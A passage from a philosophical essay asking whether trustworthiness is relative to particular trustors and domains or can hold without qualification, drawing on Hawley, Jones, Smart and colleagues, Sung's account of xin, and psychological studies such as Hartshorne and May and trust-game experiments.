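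There may be a modest answer for trustworthiness. Almost everyone counts on others not to steal from them, not to lie to them about things that matter, and to keep promises. "A trustworthy person" could mean someone who does these things for anybody. The friend plausibly meant this about Nora, and it covers everything mourners would care about without implying that she could fly a plane. It is still a domain, but one so familiar that nobody needs to mention it.

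Critics of Geach object that "bad" sometimes stands alone, with no noun implied. Someone can call a nuclear missile bad without thinking it is a defective missile. Cases of criminals show that "trustworthy" can be used in a similar way. Kelp and Simion note that a gang member who promptly carries out a killing the boss ordered is, to that extent, a trustworthy gang member. Simion and Willard-Kyle describe a professional thief who could be maximally trustworthy at fulfilling contracts to procure illicit goods, and for that very reason not trustworthy simpliciter. The obligations in their account needn't be moral.

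It makes sense to say "He's a trustworthy gang member, but he isn't trustworthy." Geach could explain this by supplying a different noun in the second half, so that the man is a trustworthy gang member but not a trustworthy person. On the obligation account, the second half is true because the speakers are interested in ordinary acts, such as paying debts to shopkeepers and not shooting people. Gang members talking among themselves have other interests, and may be speaking truly when they say "He's trustworthy." So when Simion and Willard-Kyle write that the thief isn't trustworthy simpliciter, this too should be true only in some conversations, despite the word "simpliciter."

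In their 2024 replies to critics, Kelp and Simion also describe trustworthiness simpliciter as a disposition to live up to one's obligations simpliciter. But the gang member owes it to his boss to carry out the killing and owes it to the victim not to, and he can't do both. Something has to settle which obligation matters, and on their account that is the context, even though the description sounds independent of it. Counting only genuine moral obligations would avoid this, but it would then be hard to explain how he could be a trustworthy gang member.

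### Whether the trustor comes back with the context

The same can happen with respectable people. Simion and Kelp point out that different acts count towards "Ann is a trustworthy physician" depending on whether her patients or the hospital's stakeholders are talking. Patients presumably care whether she listens, diagnoses correctly and keeps their records private. Stakeholders may care more whether she keeps to the budget and files her reports. A patient who says Ann is trustworthy and a stakeholder who says she isn't could both be right.

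A defender of the account could try to rescue the one-place form by comparing "trustworthy" with "tall". On a standard theory that D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe, "Ann is tall" is true if her height meets a standard set by the context. A basketball coach and a primary school teacher may apply different standards, but we don't conclude that height is a relation between Ann and whoever is talking about her. "Ann is trustworthy" could likewise express a property that she simply has or lacks, with the context determining which property. Trustworthiness still wouldn't be a matter of opinion, because once the patients' interests determine which property they are asking about, whether Ann has it depends on her dispositions.

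The comparison works for depth, which is a standard like the coach's, but less well for breadth. The coach and the teacher agree on Ann's height and differ only over where "tall" begins. The patients and the stakeholders are measuring different things, so they could know everything about Ann, set the same threshold, and still give opposite verdicts.

The account also makes the verdict depend on the interests of the speaker, who may not be the person relying on Ann. A remark can therefore mislead people when it is repeated. Suppose the owner of the flat accepts Nora's reference and lets her move in. A neighbour who needs a babysitter asks about the new tenant, and the owner says, "Her last landlord told me she's trustworthy." The landlord was talking about rent, and what he said was true. The neighbour thinks the remark is about looking after children, though nobody has lied. If the landlord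 had said "You can count on her for the rent", the neighbour would have known to ask somebody else.

Even if context supplies acts and not people, as on the obligation account, the absolutist has not necessarily got rid of the trustor, because the description of an act can include one. Kelp and Simion give "Ann is trustworthy when it comes to keeping your secrets" as an example of trustworthiness to do something. The word "your" refers to a trustor, as "Sarah" did in "doing things for Sarah" in Jane's case. "Keeping secrets" would have covered everybody's secrets, including those of people Ann dislikes.

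Suppose a disposition has to reach 0.80, and a local tenant wonders whether letting agent B is trustworthy with repairs. B gets repairs done 95 per cent of the time for local tenants and 60 per cent of the time for foreign students. If the act is "doing repairs for local tenants", B passes with 0.95. If it is "doing repairs", and half the tenants are foreign students, B's rate is the average, 0.775, and B fails. The broader description makes B sound worse than B is for the local tenant and better than B is for the student. To tell either of them what to expect, we have to say whose repairs we mean.

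## How much people's trustworthiness varies with partner and task

The dispute between relativists and absolutists depends partly on how real people compare with the letting agents, whose success rates were invented. Relativists assume that most of us are trustworthy only to some people and in some matters, while absolutists assume that at least a few people are trustworthy to nearly everyone in nearly everything. Psychologists have measured parts of this, but as Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) point out in *Who Is Trustworthy?*, most have studied what makes people trusting or what makes others seem trustworthy. Someone can be trustworthy without seeming so, like the locksmith with the foreign accent, so studies of actual and perceived trustworthiness need separate treatment.

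### Splitting a rating into parts

Suppose the members of a group rate one another's trustworthiness. The social relations model, a statistical method for data of this kind, treats each rating as a sum:

A's rating of B = general mean + trustor effect of A + trustee effect of B + effect of the pair

The trustor effect is how far A's average rating of others is above or below the general mean. The trustee effect is how far the average rating B receives from others is above or below that mean. The pair effect is what remains of A's rating of B after accounting for A's usual leniency and B's usual reputation.

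Here is an invented example in which Sarah and Bill rate Jane and Nora from 1 to 7:

| | Jane | Nora | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Bill | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

Sarah's trustor effect is +1.5, because her ratings average 6.5 and the general mean is 5. Jane's trustee effect is −0.5. From these effects alone, we would expect Sarah to give Jane a 6 (5 + 1.5 − 0.5). Sarah actually gives her a 7, so the pair effect is +1. The pair effect for Bill and Jane is −1, because we would expect him to give her a 3 and he gives her a 2.

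Squaring the effects and adding them up shows how much of the variation each kind accounts for. Here the trustors account for 64 per cent, the pairs for 29 per cent and the trustees for only 7 per cent. A real study would need many more people, as well as repeated ratings to distinguish a lasting pair effect from Bill's bad mood on the day.

A one-place claim about Jane, such as "Jane is trustworthy", could describe only her trustee effect, because Sarah's leniency is a fact about Sarah and we can't describe the pair effect without naming both of them.

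Stephen Jones and Priti Shah's *Diagnosing the locus of trust* (2016) used this approach to examine what influences judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity over time. At first, the trustor (the person judging) had the largest influence on all three. The trustor's influence then declined, while the influence of the trustee and of the pair grew. Eventually the trustee had the largest influence on perceived ability and integrity, but the trustor still had the largest influence on perceived benevolence.

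This gives both sides some support. If people have a general level of competence and integrity, others should gradually discover it and agree, which would increase the trustee's share. If people also treat their acquaintances differently, the pair's share should grow too. The result for benevolence is more surprising, because being kind to Sarah is quite different from being kind to Bill, so one might expect the pair to matter most. Perhaps goodwill is so hard to observe that people keep judging it by their general view of human nature.

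All of this concerns perceived trustworthiness. If a whole town is prejudiced against an honest locksmith, the locksmith has a large negative trustee effect. People can also disagree about a trustee who would treat them identically. In a *Socius* article, Robbins (2016) found that social constraints on a trustee increased trust among people who tend to attribute behavior to outside circumstances, but not among people who tend to attribute it to the person. Two customers could therefore disagree about whether to trust a mechanic bound by a strict contract, even if the mechanic would repair both their cars equally well.

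### The same sum for conduct

The model can also describe behavior if we replace A's rating of B with how often B does what A relies on B to do. The trustor effect is then how well others generally treat A.

In the invented example of the letting agents, averaged over deposits and repairs, B came through 97 per cent of the time for local tenants and 75 per cent for foreign students. C came through 85 per cent of the time for both. The trustee effects are half a percentage point either way, while the trustor and pair effects are 5.5 points each. Differences between the agents as such account for less than 1 per cent of the variation, but the choice of agent still matters to foreign students, for whom C came through 10 percentage points more often than B.

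Adding tasks to the model gives each of the forms of trustworthiness its own share of the variation:

- "B is trustworthy" can convey only the effect of B.
- "B is trustworthy to A" adds the effect of the pair.
- "B is trustworthy in D" adds the effect of B in that domain.
- "B is trustworthy to A in D" adds both, and anything peculiar to what B does for A in D.

Measuring all of these would take an experiment in which each trustee dealt with several trustors, in several tasks, more than once. In the classic study of honesty, *Studies in the nature of character*, Hartshorne, May and colleagues (1928) varied the tasks. In the 1920s, they gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. Children could, for example, copy from an answer key while marking their own work, exaggerate their athletic results, or pocket coins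 that came with a puzzle.

A correlation of 1 between two tests would mean that one result predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 that it doesn't help predict the other. Correlations between different kinds of test averaged only about 0.23, and many children who copied answers left the coins alone. Children were more consistent across similar tests, and copying from an answer key on one test had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with copying from one on a similar test some months later. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of specific habits. Honesty is not quite the same as trustworthiness, since a child can be honest on a test without anyone counting on them not to copy. But the pattern is what we would expect if trustworthiness were relative to a domain.

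Later researchers found more consistency in the same data. Roger Burton reanalysed the tests in 1963 and concluded that they showed a modest general tendency. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983), in *Behavioral development and construct validity*, argued that psychologists often miss such tendencies because they compare single measurements. Each measurement contains some error, which averages out when many are combined.

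A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. If single tests have an average correlation of r with one another, the totals of two sets of k tests should have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.23, this gives 0.73 for sets of nine tests and 0.86 for sets of twenty. So a child's overall record on twenty tests would be a very good guide to their overall record on twenty others.

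The total of nine tests would be a much poorer guide to what the child will do on a single new test, with a correlation of only 0.41. Adding more tests barely helps, because this correlation cannot exceed 0.48, the square root of r. The results therefore support both the absolutist's claim that children differ in general honesty and the relativist's claim that this general honesty leaves most of what a child does on any one test unexplained.

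Averaging removes real patterns in behavior as well as errors. A child who always copies from answer keys and never steals has two stable habits. If we combine the child's scores on tests of copying and stealing, we can no longer see the copying, which is what a teacher handing out answer keys most needs to know about.

### Returning a stranger's money

More recent studies have often used the trust game, in which A can keep some money or send it to B. The experimenter increases any amount sent, and B then decides how much to give back. The game measures B's behavior rather than other people's opinions of B, but it covers only one domain, dividing money, and the players are normally strangers.

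In *Trust from a Trait Perspective*, Thielmann describes three such studies, published with Benjamin Hilbig in 2015. They tested whether returns depend on honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes being fair to others even when one could exploit them with impunity. In the first study, 108 trustees completed a personality questionnaire and said what they would return from each of six possible amounts. On average they returned 42 per cent. The share they returned correlated at 0.42 with honesty-humility, so the trait accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation between people. Trustees returned about 13 percentage points more for each extra point on the trait's five-point scale. The other two studies, with 118 and 177 trustees, also found that people with more honesty-humility returned more.

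The trait made the same difference regardless of how much the trustor had sent. Thielmann concludes that trustworthy behaviour in the game mainly reflects unconditional kindness, though she suggests that reciprocity may matter more in close relationships.

Unconditional kindness works the same way whatever the trustor has done, which an absolutist might welcome, but it seems to be a different trait from trustworthiness. On Karen Jones's account, a trustworthy person responds to being counted on, while someone who would give money to anybody is generous whether or not anybody is counting on them. Levine and colleagues similarly object that honesty-humility predicts generosity rather than trustworthiness as such.

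They propose guilt-proneness instead, the tendency to anticipate guilt about doing wrong. In their first study, 401 American adults played a trust game online. The researchers told them that chance would decide their roles, but in fact made all of them trustees. A fictitious partner always sent a dollar, which grew to $2.50, and each participant could keep everything or return half. About half the participants returned money. Among the quarter who most expected to feel bad about their own secret wrongdoing, 65 per cent returned money, compared with 36 per cent of the quarter who least expected to feel bad.

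In a later experiment, Levine and colleagues varied how responsible participants were for their partner's outcome. People prone to guilt behaved more considerately when they were more responsible, but they weren't more generous in general. This sensitivity to responsibility is much closer to the disposition Jones describes. It is also a general trait whose effect depends on the relationship, so a person could have it all the time and still treat two people differently.

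Another of their studies compared how well guilt-proneness and feelings towards a particular partner predicted trustworthiness. The researchers measured the guilt-proneness of 139 people the evening before a laboratory session, and during the session asked how responsible they felt towards the person they were playing with. Returning half of the winnings, which were lottery tickets, had a correlation of 0.17 with guilt-proneness and 0.44 with feeling responsible. Some of that difference may arise because people answered the question about responsibility and played the game in the same session, and may have wanted to seem consistent. Still, it suggests that knowing how B regards a particular A helps predict B's behaviour towards A, even when we already know B's general character.

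Trustworthiness also varies with circumstances. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* describes an experiment by the same team in which some participants first read a code of conduct about thinking of other people, while others read instructions about looking out for themselves. Three-quarters of the first group returned the money, compared with half of the second. This difference, produced by a short text, was almost as large as the one between the most and least guilt-prone quarters in the first study. The text affected both more and less guilt-prone people, so it may not have changed which people were more trustworthy than others.

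### From one kind of conduct to another

People higher in honesty-humility also tend to cheat less. Earlier research had established this link but not its size, so *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) confirmed the link with 1,916 people and two tests in which participants could gain by being dishonest. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication* (2024), several measures of agreeableness were also linked to less dishonesty, but none predicted it beyond what honesty-humility already did.

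It seems, then, that a single trait affects conduct in at least two domains. This is good evidence against the extreme view that conduct in one domain is unrelated to conduct in another. But it doesn't follow that someone who returns a stranger's money is very likely to be honest in a test. Suppose honesty-humility has a correlation of 0.4 with each kind of conduct, and nothing else connects them. The correlation between the two kinds of conduct is then only 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

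Levine and colleagues also tested something close to the bare claim "I am trustworthy". They distinguish trait trustworthiness, a general tendency to fulfil others' positive expectations, from state trustworthiness, which is fulfilling one person's expectations about a particular action. To measure the trait, they asked participants in the first study how often they would do things like follow through on a promised favour, without specifying the other person. The average answer was 9.3 on a scale from 1 to 11. These answers correlated at 0.23 with returning the money, the same as the average correlation between the schoolchildren's tests.

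So general descriptions of people do help predict how they will behave. If you had to send money to a stranger in that first study, choosing someone from the most guilt-prone quarter would cut your chance of losing it from about 49 to 35 per cent. That would help if you were sending money to hundreds of people, but if you could send it only once, you would still be taking a considerable risk.

If adults are like the schoolchildren, Nora's record with one landlord is good evidence that she will pay the next, but weaker evidence about how she would look after a neighbour's children.

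The honesty test results don't establish whether the landlord was right to call her trustworthy, because that also depends on what the word means. A child who copied from every answer key but was honest in everything else might count as trustworthy if the word refers to average behavior, but not if it requires passing a threshold in each kind of act.

Better data also could not show how many places the word "trustworthy" has. If researchers found that people treated all their partners alike, trustworthiness might still be a relation to each of those partners, just as opening would still relate a key to a door in a building where every key opened every door. And if they found that nobody is trustworthy across the board, an absolutist could reply that the idea of trustworthiness simpliciter is clear even though it applies to nobody.

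## Defences of trustworthiness without qualification

Bill asked Jane to collect his parcel, and she forgot. If she had said, "No, ask somebody else," she still wouldn't have collected it, but Bill could have gone to the depot himself, and he couldn't have complained that she let him down.

Trustees can often accept trust, refuse it, or tell the trustor what they will and won't do. The arguments for relativism have mostly left this out, treating trustees as people who simply receive trust and then fulfil it or fail to. The main defence of the absolutist view relies on these options. Perhaps Jane could be trustworthy to everybody by helping some people and being honest with the rest.

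### Promises that B can keep

Smart and colleagues begin this defence with what makes someone good at promising. Good promisors keep their promises, and they make only promises they expect to be able to keep. Suppose someone borrows money and promises to repay it by June, expecting to have nothing to repay it with. Even if they win the lottery in May and repay all of it, they should not have made the promise.

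Jane can therefore be a good promisor without promising something to everyone. If she has promised to feed Sarah's cat and promised Bill nothing, she only has to feed the cat.

Katherine Hawley's commitment account applies much the same idea to trustworthiness. In *How to be trustworthy* (2019), she defends a core notion of trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. As Simion and Kelp explain, this requires people to be cautious about making new commitments and diligent in fulfilling existing ones, but their motives for fulfilling them don't matter.

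A commitment in this sense is not a state of mind. Lewendon-Evans's review of the book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, gives the example of accepting a party invitation and then not being bothered to leave the house. You no longer intend to go, but you are still committed to going, and your friend can fairly be annoyed. Many commitments are unstated and arise from conventions and mutual expectations.

People can break commitments without being dishonest. In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley describes a "terribly nice" person who can't say no, takes on too much, and then misses deadlines or does a slapdash job. Another overestimates his skills. Hawley thinks many of us are untrustworthy in these ways much more often than through deliberate dishonesty.

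On this account, a trustor can also be mistaken even though the trustee has done nothing wrong. Hawley imagines trusting a colleague to remind her when a meeting is, and feeling cross when the colleague doesn't. The colleague never undertook to remind her, and Hawley says that she herself is at fault. A reminder might have shown that the colleague was kind, but not that she was trustworthy.

The commitment need not even be to the trustor. In an example from Hawley, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, your daughter's friend promises her a lift home from a party. You can trust the friend to keep this promise even though it wasn't made to you. Hawley's account therefore has less need of a place for A than Jones's definition does. But the friend's commitment is still to somebody, in this case your daughter.

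### Doing what A expects, or correcting it

Smart and colleagues base trustworthiness on expectations instead of commitments. On their expectation-oriented account, B is trustworthy if B is disposed to minimise errors in what people expect of B when they depend on B. If Bill expects Jane to collect his parcel, she can avoid an error by collecting it, or by telling him that she won't so that he changes his expectation. She can also be open from the start about which favours she does, so that he never forms the expectation.

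The two accounts often lead to the same judgement, because commitments give people reason to expect things, but they differ on Hawley's colleague. Suppose the colleague notices that Hawley is waiting for a reminder and says nothing. On the commitment account she is no less trustworthy, because she has broken no commitment, but on the expectation-oriented account her silence counts against her, because a few words would have prevented the error.

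Smart and colleagues use their account to answer the three cases that seemed to support relativism.

The military drone argument depends on the premise that a trustee is untrustworthy to anyone whose interests it acts against. Smart and colleagues reject this premise because the drone can't betray trust that the red soldiers never placed in it. The confused red soldier does count on the drone for cover, so they imagine a drone that can talk and would tell such a soldier not to expect any. They compare the drone with a human soldier who refuses to defect, whom even the other side might not call untrustworthy.

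They accept that Jane does things for Sarah that she won't do for Bill, but reject the premise that she is trustworthy to Bill only if she is disposed to come through for him. In their view, it is enough that she would refuse his trust. If Bill keeps counting on her after she has refused, he has no right to feel betrayed.

However, they get this result by adding details to the case, and they admit that Jane as first described isn't trustworthy in the absolute sense. Their reply doesn't show that Jane is absolutely trustworthy if she lets Bill think she will go to the depot and then forgets. Since most people let somebody down like this now and then, the reply shows at most that an absolutely trustworthy person is possible.

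In the case of Robbins's wife, Smart and colleagues reject the premise that trustworthiness in a domain requires competence in it. They count her refusal to fly as evidence that she is trustworthy, because it keeps her husband from trusting her when doing so could kill him.

She still needs enough competence to know what she can't do and to say so. This self-knowledge seems to vary between domains, as other abilities do. If it were a single skill that people either had or lacked, trustworthiness might not depend on the domain at all. But a surgeon may know exactly which operations to refer to somebody else and not know that they drive dangerously. The surgeon would correct a patient's mistaken expectations but not a passenger's, and so even by the new standard would be trustworthy as a surgeon but not as a driver.

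The account also implies, oddly, that the driverless car should refuse the trip, because driving into the crowd would betray the pedestrians and secretly heading for the police station would deceive the terrorist. Many people would prefer the car that went to the police, but perhaps for reasons other than its trustworthiness.

### Showing others what one is

Jones's rich trustworthiness also requires B to signal reliably to A where A can count on B. Jones says in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that words alone seldom do this. She quotes Baier's point that "Trust me!" can reassure people who already trust the speaker but gives others no reason to start. B has to show competence and responsiveness by acting on them. B also sends signals without meaning to, because people share assumptions about what they can expect of one another. If a guest collapses at a fancy-dress party, someone wearing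 a nurse's uniform may need to tell people quickly that they aren't a nurse.

B must know B's own limits to signal correctly. Jones thinks friends can help by giving B a more accurate picture of these limits, and certification boards can help too.

According to Jones, richly trustworthy people indicate when trust in them is misplaced because they can't deliver, and invite the trustor to withdraw it, as the honest version of Jane does with Bill. Jones also considers the absolutist's further claim that people who have monitored and signalled their limits may have been trustworthy even in domains where nobody can rely on them. She doesn't try to refute this, and instead rests her case against calling trustworthiness a virtue on the example of the spy.

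But rich trustworthiness also requires that B have something to offer A. If Jane politely refuses everything Bill asks of her, she signals perfectly, but he can't count on her in any domain, so she isn't richly trustworthy to him. The absolutist defence keeps Jones's requirement about signals but drops this second requirement.

Smart and colleagues find support in Confucian ethics. In *Xin*, Sung (2020) analyses the Confucian attribute xin, which broadly resembles trustworthiness. Confucius said that a person without it was like a carriage without a yoke. For Sung, its characteristic feature is a match between how people present themselves and how they are. A grocer who puts up posters supporting ethically sourced food is xin if she does support it. If she doesn't, she is not xin, even if no customer ever reads the posters.

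Being straightforward takes more than literal truth. Suppose your spouse asks whether you have planned anything for your anniversary, and you answer "It's a surprise!" when you have planned nothing. Sung points out that this answer isn't straightforward, though it isn't false. Sincerity isn't enough either, because people who wrongly believe themselves to be devout sincerely present themselves as something they are not.

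Sung contrasts xin with accounts on which trustworthiness is mainly a response to A's dependence. People who are xin act earlier. They know that others have limited access to their minds, abilities and history, and they try to give accurate evidence so that others can decide how to treat them. Suppose you tell your colleagues that you are a vegetarian, and can reasonably expect them to assume your reasons are ethical and to admire you for it. If your reasons are medical, xin requires you to say so, even though you never claimed otherwise. Sung goes further here than Hawley does in the case of the colleague and the meeting, because xin makes people responsible for some mistakes that they only allowed others to make.

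Sung makes xin relative to an audience, though, so it does not give the absolutist a trustworthiness without trustors. In one of Sung's examples, Alex and Ben are best friends who both love Cassi. Ben knows how Alex feels, hides his own feelings, and treats Cassi coldly. He fails to be xin to Alex, who would confide in him less freely if he knew, but not to Cassi, although his coldness misrepresents his feelings to her as well. Xin applies only where people can reasonably expect the way they present themselves to make others relate to them more favourably, and Ben expects his coldness to put Cassi off.

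Sung distinguishes being xin in one domain from being a "xin person", which involves many domains, but analyses only the first. So the absolutist can use Sung's idea that trustworthy people prevent false expectations, but still has to explain how a person could do this for all audiences at once.

### Trustworthiness as a trait of character

Nancy Potter's defence of a general kind of trustworthiness relies more on character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes specific trustworthiness, which belongs to particular relationships, from full trustworthiness, a disposition to be trustworthy towards everyone. Fully trustworthy people take care of what others entrust to them because of their character. Like Aristotle's virtuous person, they do so neither too much nor too little.

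According to Potter, fully trustworthy people respond to trust appropriately, given their relationship to the trustor and the other virtues they have or should have. They don't have to do whatever others trust them to do. Somebody could refuse to hide a murder for a friend and still be fully trustworthy.

Jones objects that if trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and nothing could require us to show a vice. Yet a spy ought to be untrustworthy to a genocidal enemy. Potter could answer that the spy disappoints the enemy's trust without being untrustworthy, or that the spy is untrustworthy only in the specific sense, not the full one.

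Both answers let us say "the spy is trustworthy" without naming a trustor. But we still have to mention the trustor to explain what the spy should do, because an appropriate response depends partly on who B is to A. For example, we can't tell how a fully trustworthy doctor would respond to a request for medical records without knowing whether it came from the patient or the patient's employer.

### The person who never says yes

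On the accounts of Hawley and of Smart and colleagues, it seems that a person can be perfectly trustworthy without helping anyone. A recluse who avoids all commitments has no unfulfilled ones, as Hawley requires. Somebody who answers every request with "Don't count on me" causes no errors in anyone's expectations, as Smart and colleagues require.

Hawley recognises such people and calls their over-caution a "clean-hands" vice. They offer only to try to meet a deadline, and they never volunteer information in case it is wrong. In her book, she accepts that trustworthiness, considered narrowly, usually directs us away from new commitments, and that this has drawbacks for us and for those around us. She can therefore say that over-cautious people are trustworthy and that their fault is something else, such as being ungenerous.

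Simion and Kelp think this is the wrong result in at least some cases. They imagine a self-driving car that won't commit to taking you to City Hall, or to anything else. They think this car isn't trustworthy, or is at least less trustworthy than one that accepts trips but doesn't always complete them.

It may be fairer to call the first car useless than untrustworthy, because it misleads nobody, whereas the second might leave a passenger stranded on a motorway at night. But that doesn't make the first car trustworthy. As with Robbins's wife and planes, something can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and a car that has never started seems to belong in between.

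The same gap weakens the reply about Jane. By refusing Bill honestly, she spares him a disappointment and avoids being untrustworthy to him. That is not enough for the absolutist, who needs her to be trustworthy to Bill, as she is to Sarah.

Hawley also answers that people can't always avoid commitments by declining them, because some come with roles. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a best friend who fails to support you in hard times. You would be right to feel betrayed even if they had never promised to support you. Hawley also thinks that people who enter a role often take on what she calls meta-commitments, or commitments to take on further commitments. A taxi driver on duty is presumably committed to accepting passengers, so a driver who turns everyone away still has an unfulfilled commitment.

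This deals with the taxi driver better than with the recluse, who has hardly any roles. Simion and Kelp also doubt that it works for machines. If a machine's commitments come from its design, its meta-commitments should too. But a general kind such as "cancer diagnostic AI" has no design plan, since only individual products do. So a car designed to refuse every trip would be keeping all its commitments.

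### When people have to depend on B

Correcting somebody's expectations helps them only if they have an alternative. Suppose Bill lives on an island with one doctor, who dislikes him and tells him frankly that she will never treat him. He believes her. When his appendix bursts, he has to send for her anyway.

Jones calls such dependencies "inescapable", since we have to count on an outcome that we gravely doubt. The doctor has given Bill an accurate expectation, so she has made no error by the standard of Smart and colleagues, but it would be perverse to call her trustworthy to him. Hawley's account does better here, because the doctor's role commits her to treating patients whether she likes them or not, and she can't end that commitment just by announcing that she won't honour it.

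People who never agreed to deal with B may be in Bill's position. For example, a driverless car could carry a sign saying that it doesn't stop for pedestrians. Everyone who read the sign would know what to expect, but people who had no other road to cross would be in as much danger as before.

Sometimes B can neither do what A expects nor correct A's expectation. Shemmer imagines that friends ask you to look after their baby for two hours. You agree, but warn them that half an hour after that you have to catch a train to an important meeting. The two hours pass, they don't come back, and you can't reach them. You could miss the meeting, leave the baby with a neighbour you don't know well, or take her with you on the train. You were open about your limits, and nobody's expectations cover what has happened. Shemmer observes that the spirit of your commitment rules out selling the baby but leaves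 many other options open. An account based on keeping your friends' expectations accurate gives you little help, and Shemmer's own standard, what the trustor would have wanted, makes trustworthiness depend on the trustor again.

Not everyone is free to correct mistaken expectations. Hawley notes that poverty, poor health, social exclusion and imbalances of power all make it harder to be trustworthy. A cleaner whose employer sets an impossible schedule may agree to it to avoid losing the job, and then fail to keep to it. The same cleaner may openly tell a friend, "I can't manage Thursday." A disposition to correct mistaken expectations can therefore vary between trustors, just as a disposition to do favours can.

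### Orders to win trust and betray it

The drone's defence was that it never encouraged the red soldiers to trust it. Smart and colleagues consider a soldier who lacks this defence. The soldier is committed to always acting in blue force's interests, which require winning red force's trust and then betraying it. The soldier must therefore betray either red force by carrying out the plan or blue force by abandoning it.

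They concede that the soldier cannot be trustworthy to both sides, but answer that people should form commitments that don't compete. A commitment can have conditions. An employee's duties to a company end when the job does, and a soldier's promise of obedience could similarly exclude orders to deceive.

This is sensible advice, and Hawley's good promisors would follow it. But it implies that the soldier in the example took on too broad a commitment and so lost the chance to be trustworthy without qualification. An absolutist can accept this, since the view requires only that some trustees be trustworthy in that way.

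However, if Jones's spy had followed this advice and joined the liberation army on condition of never deceiving anyone, the spy might have been trustworthy to both sides but would have been no use in stopping the genocide. If Smart and colleagues are right about what absolute trustworthiness requires, a good person should sometimes give it up.

People can also count on B for opposite things even when B's commitments are compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case that Andrew Kirton uses against Hawley. After a warship sank, enlisted men were struggling in the water while their officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. The navy men who came to the rescue were committed to saving officers first. One enlisted man trusted them to ignore that commitment, and when they kept to it, he nearly drowned and felt betrayed.

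The rescuers' orders were clear and, as far as the example goes, consistent. Hawley could say that the man's trust was mistaken, because the rescuers had no commitment to him that took priority over their commitment to the officers. If his sense of betrayal was justified, being trustworthy requires more than keeping one's commitments. Smart and colleagues might say that the rescuers should have corrected his expectation, but telling a drowning man that officers would be saved first would hardly have made them more trustworthy to him.

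### The candid enemy

Lewendon-Evans quotes another of Hawley's examples, in which a deeply honourable person campaigns to have her imprisoned for real and heinous crimes. Hawley knows that the campaigner bears her ill will, and she can't rely on them for help, but she needn't distrust them, because they are straightforward about it all. She uses the example to show that ill will isn't enough to make distrust appropriate. An absolutist might add that the red soldiers can think of the drone in the same way.

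An enemy's candour is less impressive when the enemy is worse. Suppose a racketeer who always carries out his threats tells a shopkeeper that he will burn down her shop on Friday unless she pays him. She can't pay, and she correctly expects him to burn it down. If the accuracy of her expectations were all that mattered to his trustworthiness, he would become less trustworthy by relenting on Thursday night.

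Smart and colleagues avoid this absurd result because they count only errors that arise when somebody places trust in B. The shopkeeper isn't trusting the racketeer to burn down her shop, so whether he does makes no difference to his trustworthiness. But then his candour can't count in his favour either, because she placed no trust in him here that he could have betrayed.

The shopkeeper may trust him in a narrower matter. If she manages to pay, she will be counting on him to leave the shop alone, and he may be entirely trustworthy about that. But this is only one domain, and it would be strange to conclude from it that he is trustworthy to her without qualification.

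Sung's treatment of a similar case seems better. Someone who openly expresses racist views, and doesn't expect the audience to welcome them, is not xin to that audience but can't be faulted for failing to be xin. If the same person expects a sympathetic audience to like these views, they are xin to it. Sung notes that xin is therefore not always ethically desirable. Likewise, the candid enemy may be trustworthy to his allies, and neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy to the people he openly threatens.

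### Equal weight for every error

Smart and colleagues don't claim that their account rules out relative trustworthiness. They think trustworthiness is relative when B gives some trustors' expectations more significance than others', and absolute when B gives errors in all of them equal significance. They don't put this as a formula, but we could write the total error that B tries to keep low as

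E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Each number stands for one trustor's expectation. The error e is 0 if B does what that trustor expects after any correction, and 1 if B doesn't. The weight w is how much that error matters to B. Jones's spy gives the liberation army's expectations a weight of 1 and the enemy's a weight of 0. An absolutely trustworthy B gives everybody's expectations the same weight.

Strictly equal weights lead to some bad choices. Suppose B's car breaks down, and B's phone has only enough charge for one message. Ten friends who share a group chat expect B at the cinema, and a neighbour expects B to bring insulin. Equal weights favour messaging the friends, since that would correct ten mistaken expectations instead of one, but B should obviously warn the neighbour.

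Smart and colleagues could let the weights depend on how much is at stake for each person, as long as B applied the same rule to everyone. This would still be impartial, since nobody's expectations would matter more because of who they were. But B would need to know a lot about each trustor's situation, including whether they have diabetes.

With either set of weights, the sum has a term for every trustor. Equal weights mean that B has no favourites, but the sum still depends on trustors, because there is no error unless somebody expects something of B. On this account, "B is trustworthy" names no trustor because it generalises over all of them.

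An absolutist might reply that such a generalisation can reflect something important about B. We call a donor with type O negative blood "universal", without naming a recipient, to mean that nearly anyone can receive the donor's red blood cells. This is true because of a single fact about the donor, the absence of the red-cell antigens most likely to provoke an immune reaction. Perhaps a single fact about B, such as a settled concern not to mislead anyone, could likewise explain why B is trustworthy to everybody. It would then be natural to say that trustworthiness simpliciter is this concern.

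This is probably the best case for the absolutist view, and people with such a concern may well exist. But the donor gives all the recipients the same thing, while Jane gives Sarah her parcel and Bill an honest refusal. She does give everyone a truthful answer about what she will do, but that is only one domain among many, although a very useful one. If Bill hears that she is trustworthy in this sense, he knows that he can believe her answer, but not whether it will be yes.

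For some purposes that isn't enough. The flat owner who rang Nora's previous landlord wanted to know whether the rent would arrive. An assurance only that Nora would give fair warning before missing a payment would have been little comfort.

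## Institutions and technical systems that serve many trustors

The owner of the flat can ask Nora about the rent and get an answer meant only for her. A public health agency can't answer eight million people individually, so it usually publishes one report for everyone who depends on it.

Jane treated Sarah and Bill differently because she cared more about one of them. An institution that favours no one may still serve some people better than others, because the same conduct can suit people differently.

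### One warning for two publics

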